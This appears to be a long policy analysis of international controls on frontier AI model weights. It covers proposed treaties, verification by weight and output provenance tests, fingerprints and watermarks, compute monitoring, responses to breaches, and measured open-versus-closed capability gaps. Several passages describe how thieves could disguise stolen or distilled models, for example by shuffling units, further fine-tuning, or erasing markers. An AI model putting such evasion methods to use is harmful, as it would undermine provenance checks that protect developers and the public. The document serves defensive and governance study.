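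If an American company posted a listed model's weights for anyone to download, it would break the rule that clause 4 requires its government to enforce. A fine would not undo the release, so the government would need the power to stop a release in advance, and the First Amendment might limit that power. The millions of people who downloaded the file would also be accepting a listed item, which is a flaw in clause 3. If the body took published models off the list, a company could end the controls on its own model by publishing it. It would be better to exempt ordinary downloaders but keep the duties of the publisher and its government.

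Finally, suppose a company in a country with no frontier developer distils a listed model through false accounts. Clause 3 forbids this, and the company's own government would have promised to punish it. This is a considerable advantage over American sanctions, which reach the company only through its property and its dealings with others. The phrase "large volumes" exempts the doctoral student who asks 2,000 questions. But the evidence of distillation would still be in the provider's logs, and the company could claim under clause 6 that it had built the model itself, which inspectors could test only by seeing its training data.

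### The proposals compared

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would apply the same training limits to every member, including the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. Their non-proliferation measures therefore mainly target states outside the agreement, starting with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

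However, members would not have equal power. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add others later. The related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would give five of 15 council seats to the UN Security Council's permanent members and have a conference of all parties elect members to the other ten. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision.

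Such a broad halt has little historical precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes controlling chips instead of models. His Secure Chips Agreement borrows the supply rule in Article III of the NPT. Members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found to comply with its safeguards. Such a rule suits chips better than weights because chips are physical and buyers must keep purchasing new generations to stay at the frontier. Many steps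 in making chips also depend on one to three companies each, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield expects China would probably stay outside the agency at first, so the agreement would begin among American allies. He accepts that the agreement might encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips elsewhere. In 2024 he thought self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away for countries under controls. China Telecom has since trained a large model on Huawei chips, although the model is well below the frontier. Belfield's agreement wouldn't stop a state from stealing weights and running them on chips it already has, so it would work best alongside a duty not to acquire models.

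*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes lighter obligations for the major powers. Its non-proliferation section is mainly about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and require safeguards in the models themselves. The major powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage their rivals' most dangerous projects. This strategy is closer to Resolution 1540 than the other proposals are. Rivals could adopt it without trusting each other's promises, but it offers other countries little in return for their restraint.

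### When a leader gains by sharing

The leader in an AI race might prefer to share some technology if that persuades a rival to stop racing. Stafford and Trager tested this idea with a game between two states. In each round, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. The first state to pass an unknown threshold reaches "transformative AI" and wins a lasting advantage.

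Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

In one of their examples, research costs a state 1 unit a round, and each state that does research adds 0.25 to both sides' expected accident losses. Each state therefore expects to lose 0.5 a round to accidents in a race and 0.25 under the bargain. The bargain also saves the laggard its research spending, but the laggard gives up the chance to win. The leader is sure to win, though it loses some of its advantage in the meantime. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it.

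With these numbers, the bargain holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap because it no longer feared a race.

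More generally, the result depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any bargain. If their value is in a middle range, with high stakes and the final breakthrough probably far off, the states avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, both states race regardless of the gap.

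The bargain can hold even if both sides can keep some of their work secret. A laggard that could do research in secret may still decide against it if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. Paying the laggard to stay out is sometimes less stable, because the gap keeps growing. Once the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal.

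This kind of sharing can fit with a duty not to transfer frontier models, because the leader hands over only older knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that it could share everything it had produced up to a certain date. Under the illustrative clauses, a possessor could hand over each model once the expert body removed it from the list. That would suit a government protecting its lead, but it would be dangerous for a model that could help make biological weapons, which should stay on the list however old it is. The game has only two players, so it doesn't cover what happens if terrorists obtain the shared technology. The leader in the game also never slows down.

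Sharing safety research would carry less of that risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and whose safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full rate. In one scenario, the follower commits to using the leader's safety research. A leader has a selfish reason to share that research if an accident in the follower's country could harm the leader's own people.

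Rivals may also hold back without any sharing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which two companies choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady rate. A disaster that would hurt both becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. Both companies race if the danger is low, while the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder when companies can hide their latest models, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. The game has no third company that could steal from the two or overtake them, so in practice such a pause would also need controls on outsiders.

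### Two classes of state, and access as the return

The objection that non-nuclear governments raised in the 1960s applies strongly to AI. A treaty that froze the present distribution of frontier models would leave most countries permanently dependent on American and Chinese companies. Belfield expects the same complaint about his chip agreement from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips. The illustrative clauses give every state the same duties, but a country without the money and chips to train a frontier model would gain little from the right to train one.

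The usual reply is that these countries want the models' capabilities, which they can get over the internet without the weights. A hospital in Kenya could use the best available model as soon as one in California could. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see a safety argument for letting users reach advanced AI only through an interface. The nuclear treaty is a rough precedent. Under Article V, non-nuclear states were meant to get any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, although Articles I and II barred them from receiving the explosive devices.

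But access is a weaker return than it looks. Stafford and Trager mention it as an alternative to paying the laggard, and it seems to have the same flaw as payment. A country that only uses a service doesn't learn how to build one, so it falls further behind, and the provider has less and less to lose by cutting it off. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that a government can cut off access worldwide in an evening.

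A treaty could make the promise more credible by requiring possessors on both sides to serve all members. A country that lost access to American models could then turn to Chinese ones, and each government would know that a cut-off would send customers to its rival. Handing over older models as they left the list would help more, because nobody could switch those off. These guarantees would still not give other countries a say in how developers build the models. They would have to seek that through seats on the governing body.

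### What Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss

The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI, but it is far from an agreement of this kind. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. A Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

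The channel and dialogue they announced are for communication and do not oblige anyone to withhold a model or refrain from copying one. The incident channel could still help with non-proliferation if both governments agreed that a leak of weights counted as an incident. Each could then warn the other before a criminal group used the weights.

Both governments have continued to act alone on transfers. China proposed its export catalogue three weeks after the announcement, the United States sanctioned Chinese companies over files stolen from Google a few days later, and BIS tightened its rules on rented chips in November. An agreement to keep the most dangerous weights from terrorists and criminals would probably be the easiest place to start, because neither government would have to give up its own models or trust the other to stop building them.

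## Checking compliance and answering a breach

A government that promises not to transfer a frontier model, or not to acquire one, will want evidence that others are keeping the same promise. Inspectors can't get that evidence by checking a government's models against its declared inventory, because a government that secretly gives an ally a copy of the weights still holds everything it declared.

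Each promise calls for different evidence. Inspectors would have to account for every copy of a model that ever left a possessor's servers to confirm that it has not transferred the model. Confirming that an acquirer doesn't hold a model would mean ruling out a file that could be on a single hard drive anywhere in the country. Confirming that nobody is using a forbidden training method would mean finding out how researchers work, and a researcher can carry the method in her head. Inspectors can't fully prove any of this, but they can make cheating riskier by combining several kinds of incomplete evidence. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a bad combination can create new vulnerabilities instead of covering old ones.

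### Logs and outside audits

The best evidence about transfers is in the possessor's own records. Access logs show who opened or copied the weights, and network records show how much data left the site. An auditor can compare both with the list of approved copies. If 300 gigabytes left one night and no customer received them, the possessor has to explain the transfer.

A clean record is weaker evidence than one that shows a breach, because an intruder may have deleted entries and a possessor that wants to cheat can write its own. Auditors would therefore want to measure outgoing traffic with equipment that the developer's staff can't alter, and to store the logs somewhere else. Someone also has to read the logs, since theft can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did when Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year.

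An inspector who can examine weights closely may also be able to steal them, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. As a precaution, the inspector can keep only a hash of the weights file. If the identical file turned up abroad, its hash would match. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so inspectors need other tests to identify an altered copy.

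### Comparing two models' weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so a copy usually still resembles the original, but this resemblance must be distinguished from coincidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the thousands of interchangeable units in each layer of a model. Shuffling these units, along with their connections, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the model's answers. Two models that started training from different random numbers would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a model and its fine-tuned copy keep them there. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how closely their positions match.

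Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models that shared one design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. They also confirmed that the Mistral model leaked in 2024 descended from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built another that pairs units by how they respond to the same inputs. It still recognised related models after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate. Simpler measures are more fragile. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the similarity score from one direct comparison of weights fell almost to zero after pruning.

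A public dispute in 2025 showed why inspectors need to agree on a test before they judge whether one model was derived from another. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), published anonymously, claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The analysis compared how widely certain weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, while most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that the dispute was argued in the international press, with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

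Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for such disputes that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. In 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent, it never wrongly flagged a match. Its false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, because a tool with that rate would have about one chance in 20 of making no mistakes in 107 such comparisons.

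These tests need the suspect model's weights, which a state hiding a stolen model would not hand over. They also miss distilled models, which don't reuse the original's weights.

### Comparing what two models write

If inspectors can only query a suspect model, they can compare its answers with those of the original model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the openings of random texts and counted how often two models chose the same next token. They classified a model as derived only if it agreed with its supposed parent significantly more often than with each of a set of unrelated control models.

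Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived. Asking more questions found more copies but also flagged more models that were merely similar. The choice of control models mattered even more. With four picked at random, fewer than 10% of flags were correct on the more varied of two benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a copy.

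Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. They instead use a more distinctive trace, left by the order of the training data. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data, that order should have no bearing on which texts an unrelated model has memorized better, so the test can have an exact false-alarm rate.

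They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model matching so strongly was about one in 100 million or less. Three of the copies that best evaded detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Extensive further training also weakened the trace. After one model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to bring the chance of a false match below one in 10,000, compared with five million tokens for the ordinary tests on similar models.

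Outsiders can check the result only if the developer reveals the order of some of its training data, which it may regard as secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Disclosing that much would be reasonable to obtain evidence in a serious dispute. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares answers to 250 fixed questions, does not treat similarity between outputs as reliable proof of exact origin.

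### Markers planted in advance

A possessor can make a later test easier by training its model to give unusual answers to secret questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such markers in a model with eight billion parameters without making it noticeably worse, and found that markers persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. They give a limit on the chance of a false claim:

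chance of a false claim ≤ exp(-2 x (m - M/k)² / M)

Here M is the number of secret questions, m is the number of matches the owner requires, and 1/k is the highest chance that an unrelated model gives the planted answer to one question. The main experiments used k = 3. With that value, if the owner asks 100 questions and requires more than 60 matches, the chance of a false claim is at most about seven in ten million.

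The owner may be able to use each marker only once, because revealing it lets the holder of a copy block that question, so it helps to have thousands. The owner can also put different markers in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked model shows which licensed recipient it came from. In an agreement, this helps inspectors tell a recipient's breach from a theft at the developer. But recipients who compare their copies may be able to hide the source. Some markers also don't last. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning entirely erased one earlier kind.

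Detecting distillation requires a marker in the original model's answers. A provider can add one by watermarking, which uses a secret key to steer the model's random choices between plausible words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint trace of the key. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect model's answers with text made under the real key and under many decoy keys. If the real key fits better than all 999 decoys, the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000.

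In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 models from one teacher on mathematical problems. At that false-alarm rate, they detected 79% of them with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%. Compression, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the trace, but further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from the models' answers alone. A positive result also doesn't show whether the developer collected the marked text through false accounts or found it on the internet. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect detection of distillation without a planted watermark, but only in a test with one teacher and small students.

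### How often an accusation would be wrong

The share of inspectors' accusations that are right depends on how common copying is, as well as on how accurate their test is. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 models, of which 500, or 5%, are illicit copies. Their test catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of other models. It therefore flags 475 copies and 190 of the 9,500 other models. If the inspectors accuse the developers of all 665 flagged models, only about 71% of the accusations are right.

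| Rule for making an accusation | Copies caught, out of 500 | Innocent models accused, out of 9,500 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| Two fully independent tests both flag it | 451 | 4 | 99% |
| Two tests both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 451 | 95 | 83% |
| One test that catches 45% of copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 225 | 10 | 96% |

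Requiring a positive result on a second, equally accurate test nearly eliminates false accusations, but it raises the number of missed copies from 25 to 49. This holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two tests that both compare answers might flag the same model, even though it isn't a copy, because it was trained on the same data as the original. A test for a planted marker and a comparison of weights would be a better pair.

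The last row uses the weaker detection rate from the watermark experiment. For accusations, a test that misses more than half the copies but rarely flags a model that isn't a copy can be more useful than one that catches nearly all the copies. The published figures for tests that compare models' answers also need careful interpretation, because 383 of the 531 models in Nikolić and colleagues' larger benchmark were derived from another model. Where copies are rarer, a smaller share of accusations would be correct.

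Inspectors can also make a positive result more reliable by testing only models that other evidence already suggests are copies. If half the models they test are copies, about 98% of the models the original test flags will be copies.

### Watching computing sites instead of files

The chips needed to train a frontier model are harder to hide than a file. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher also thinks that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, which would make new chips fairly easy to track.

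Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn what the chips are being used for. The operator could declare every job, and inspectors could repeat a random sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. If they repeat 1% of the jobs and the operator has falsified 300 entries, they have about a 5% chance of missing all 300. If the records identify the weights used in each job, the same check could expose a stolen model. The check does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

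Scher's other main option is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. Groups that train a large model together must exchange updates constantly, but they need little communication to answer users' questions. The limit would therefore obstruct a large training run but let existing models keep working.

Monitoring chips can partly substitute for monitoring weights, because a state gains less from a stolen model if it can't improve the model or run it for millions of users. This substitute fails when the thief needs only a few copies of the model. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so it could run the 500-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier example with half the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues set as the limit for unmonitored sites.

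The same limit is much more effective against training. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But they could do 10^21 operations of fine-tuning in less than two days, enough to adapt a stolen model for many purposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as training. They consider this a reason to halt development earlier.

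### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People are the main source of evidence about forbidden methods. Inspectors can interview researchers separately about their work and compare their accounts with training records. Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. If a model performs far better than its computing power would suggest, inspectors have a reason to ask why, though good data could also explain the result. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points in his proposed treaty.

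An employee can reveal a secret project that tests of public models would miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum for people who report violations, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates such programmes as highly feasible within a year. Asylum protects an employee who can leave the country, but it does less for relatives who stay behind. A disgruntled employee can also be wrong, so inspectors should look for documents or a second witness.

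Intelligence agencies can find hidden sites by tracking purchases and electricity use and by intercepting messages. But they often can't show their evidence without exposing how they got it, and the accused state can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials were confident that Iraq had weapons stockpiles, but inspectors never found them. Intelligence is therefore better used to choose where to inspect than to prove a breach.

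### Matching the response to the proof

Scher and colleagues would answer a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The proof required should rise with the harm that a mistaken response would do. The standards below are suggestions that an agreement could adopt.

| Response | Harm if the accusation is wrong | Proof to require |
|---|---|---|
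| Private notice and questions | Little | One credible sign, such as a tip or a positive descent test |
| Inspection at short notice | Exposure of commercial or military secrets | Specific facts about a particular site or model |
| Temporary suspension of access to models or chips | Lost business and interrupted services | A breach is more likely than not, on two independent kinds of evidence |
| Public finding, followed by sanctions | Lasting damage to companies and relations | Clear and convincing evidence, which an independent panel has examined and the accused has had a chance to answer |
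| Sabotage of a project | Retaliation, deaths or war | Near certainty of a breach, grave and imminent danger, and no milder measure that would work |

On this scale, the test whose accusations are right 71% of the time justifies a notice and perhaps an inspection, but not sanctions. The inspection could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member request a "challenge inspection" of another. Scher would borrow this procedure. If a state refuses, the others might suspend its access in response. They shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of a breach, because the state may be protecting lawful secrets.

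The panel must also decide who is responsible. A descent test may show that a company has a stolen model, but not that its government helped. The government should first have a chance to seize the copies and punish the company. Sanctions on the country would be justified if its government took part or refused to act. A possessor that promptly reports a theft from its own servers should be treated more leniently than one that hides it, or developers will have a reason to hide thefts.

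Gathering strong proof takes time, and a thief can copy a model within minutes. An agreement should therefore allow harmless steps, such as warning other developers and preserving logs, to be taken immediately on weak evidence. Any suspension should end after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the panel renews it.

Sabotage is a poor response to a theft of weights. It might stop a training run at a large site, but backups elsewhere would survive. It is also the response most likely to start a wider conflict, so it makes sense, if ever, only against a project that depends on a site the saboteur can reach.

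### Once the weights are out

The first hours after a theft matter most, because there may still be only a few copies. The developer can close the route the thief used, and police can seize known servers. Sites that host models can remove the file and scan new uploads for altered versions. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample a model with seven billion parameters. If the file has already spread through private networks, these steps will only make it less convenient to get.

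Governments can still restrict large-scale use. They can forbid cloud companies from running the model and businesses from selling services based on it, and use descent tests to look for disguised versions. Planted markers would help because inspectors could check for them by querying a commercial service, without seeing its weights. These measures would not stop a criminal group from running the model on one server.

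Defenders therefore have to limit the harm the model can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer can quickly give security teams access to it. If it can help make biological weapons, governments can tighten checks on people who order the necessary materials and prepare medical defences, although these take much longer than a software update.

A state caught with stolen weights might agree to delete them, and inspectors could watch it wipe the servers. But they couldn't confirm that no other copy existed, or that nobody had already distilled the model into another. The agreement could instead require years of inspections at the state's large computing sites and restore its access to foreign models and chips in stages. Meanwhile, the developer would need to protect its next model and the methods behind it.

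## Measuring how much delay the controls buy and what they cost

Rivals eventually build their own version of most capabilities, so a control can usually only delay them. Delay here means the time from when a capability first appears to when the people the control targets have it. Suppose an American developer builds a model in March that can break into company networks, and a hostile government has an equally good one in September. The delay is six months, but if the government would have needed five months without any control, the control added only one.

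Testers can measure something close to the six months by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because a control's targets can run an open model from the day its developer publishes it.

### The measured gaps

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months.

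*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the gap in cyber-attack ability. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute concluded that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind frontier closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

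CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cyber-attacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier. To combine the results, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty on one scale:

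chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty - capability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for capability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

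UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares Kimi K3 with other models but doesn't estimate its lag in months. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Whether Kimi K3 can be said to have this capability depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. At a 10% success rate, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network a failed attempt might alert them.

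| Tester and date | Open model | What the test covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
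| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | No figure |

### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight months using a set of benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them private. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of converting programs into other languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and some of the questions may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which makes the gap look larger. CAISI avoided that problem by running the models on its own servers.

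Testers also measure the delay in different ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks back from each open model to the first closed model with an equal score. By that method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June because it matched GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. This method shows how old a capability was when it became freely available. A government deciding whether to restrict Fable would want to know how long an open model would take to match it, which nobody could measure in June.

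The two can differ widely when closed models improve in jumps. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict when an open model will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Some widely quoted gaps between Chinese and American models are differences in test scores, which don't convert easily into months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison from October 2026 in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one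 on a different index.

Rankings change quickly as well. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September because American developers had released new models. An October comparison of cyber abilities in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. That is longer than CAISI's July figure for GLM-5.2, but the tests differed, so it is weak evidence that the gap had grown.

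### How much of the gap comes from controls

None of these figures isolates the effect of controlling weights or methods. BIS never enforced its 2025 control on weights, so that control can't explain a gap in 2026. Chinese developers may trail because they have fewer advanced chips, less money or smaller staffs. The measured gap also depends on when American companies choose to release their models. If Anthropic waits three months to release a finished model, the measured gap is three months shorter than the real one.

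Isolating a control's effect would require knowing when the same rivals would have caught up without it. The closest evidence comes from anonymous sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. By then, Anthropic had attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers.

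This is some evidence that blocking distillation slows a rival, but it doesn't show by how much. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. If that is true, the delay to the larger model is longer than the delay in capability.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models soon, because copied answers help in the later stages of training. He expects limits on rented chips to matter more for the next generation, which needs large new training runs. Tom's Hardware projects that the two together could widen the gap to nine months.

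### The fastest route sets the delay

An acquirer will normally use the quickest available route, so the delay is the time that route takes. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that stealing a model would take one month, waiting for someone to publish an equally capable one four months, distilling it six months, and rediscovering the method nine months. The delay would then be one month.

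| Routes closed | Fastest route left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Theft | 1 month |
| Distillation only | Theft | 1 month |
| Theft | Open release | 4 months |
| Theft and open release | Distillation | 6 months |
| Theft, open release and distillation | Rediscovery | 9 months |

Securing the weights raises the delay from one month to four, and further spending on security won't raise it beyond that. Ending distillation adds no delay while theft remains easy, but it adds three months once the other two routes are closed. A government that evaluated each control separately could therefore wrongly conclude that distillation didn't matter.

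In practice, security only makes theft less likely. If a thief has a 50% chance of succeeding in the first month and otherwise fails for good, the delay is equally likely to be one month or four, for an average of 2.5 months. Reducing the thief's chance to 10% raises the average to 3.7 months.

The routes also depend on who the acquirer is. A criminal gang cannot rediscover a frontier method and would have trouble distilling a good copy, so it has to wait until somebody else publishes or leaks a model. Holding back open releases would therefore delay the gang far more than a state with its own developers. The gang could still benefit if a developer in such a state distilled the model and published the result.

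The measured gaps are a rough guide to the open-release time in this example. If open models keep arriving four to eight months after the closed models they match, better protection of weights can't raise the delay much beyond that, but it can still stop the delay from falling to a few weeks.

### What the controls cost

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic cut off customers worldwide, and the licence requirement for Fable lasted 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task. There seems to be no public figure for their losses. Some of those customers were defending computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. This gives some idea of what a longer interruption could cost, although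 organisations that buy such tools may also be better run in other ways.

Allies may respond by building alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the directive to American control of the GPS satellites. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The risk of losing access led Europe to develop its own system, Galileo, and Russia and China also invested in theirs. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. An alternative to frontier AI could cost more because it would need constant renewal. It would also be hard to make independent. The National Law Review reports that more than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model use an American one, and that South Korea reportedly dropped Naver from its national programme for relying on components trained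 elsewhere.

Customers can switch to Chinese open-weight models much sooner than their governments can build alternatives. Chinese models already handled most of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, with much of that use hard to track. It attributed this to their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, so controls probably explain only part of the shift. Many customers would have noticed the difference in cost without any directive. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

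The fall in foreign talent coming to the United States is alarming but hard to attribute to controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. The fall came entirely before the June directive, so immigration policy and better opportunities elsewhere are more likely causes. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. A deemed export rule for training methods might drive away some foreign researchers already in the country, and losing even a tenth of them could do more harm than the rule prevented.

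Controls can also slow safety research. UK AISI says that some of the work by its model transparency team needs access to weights. Researchers outside the leading companies usually have to do such work on open models, so a rule that blocked the release of the most capable ones would leave them studying older systems. There is no good estimate of how much this would slow their research.

Controls also give more power to governments and companies that already have it. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. When governments also decide who may use the best models, customers depend on those governments' goodwill as well as on a few companies. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI accepted US government approval rights over certain customers. Nobody can measure this dependence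 in months or dollars, but it would matter a great deal to a country in a dispute with the United States.

### Missiles, centrifuges and chips

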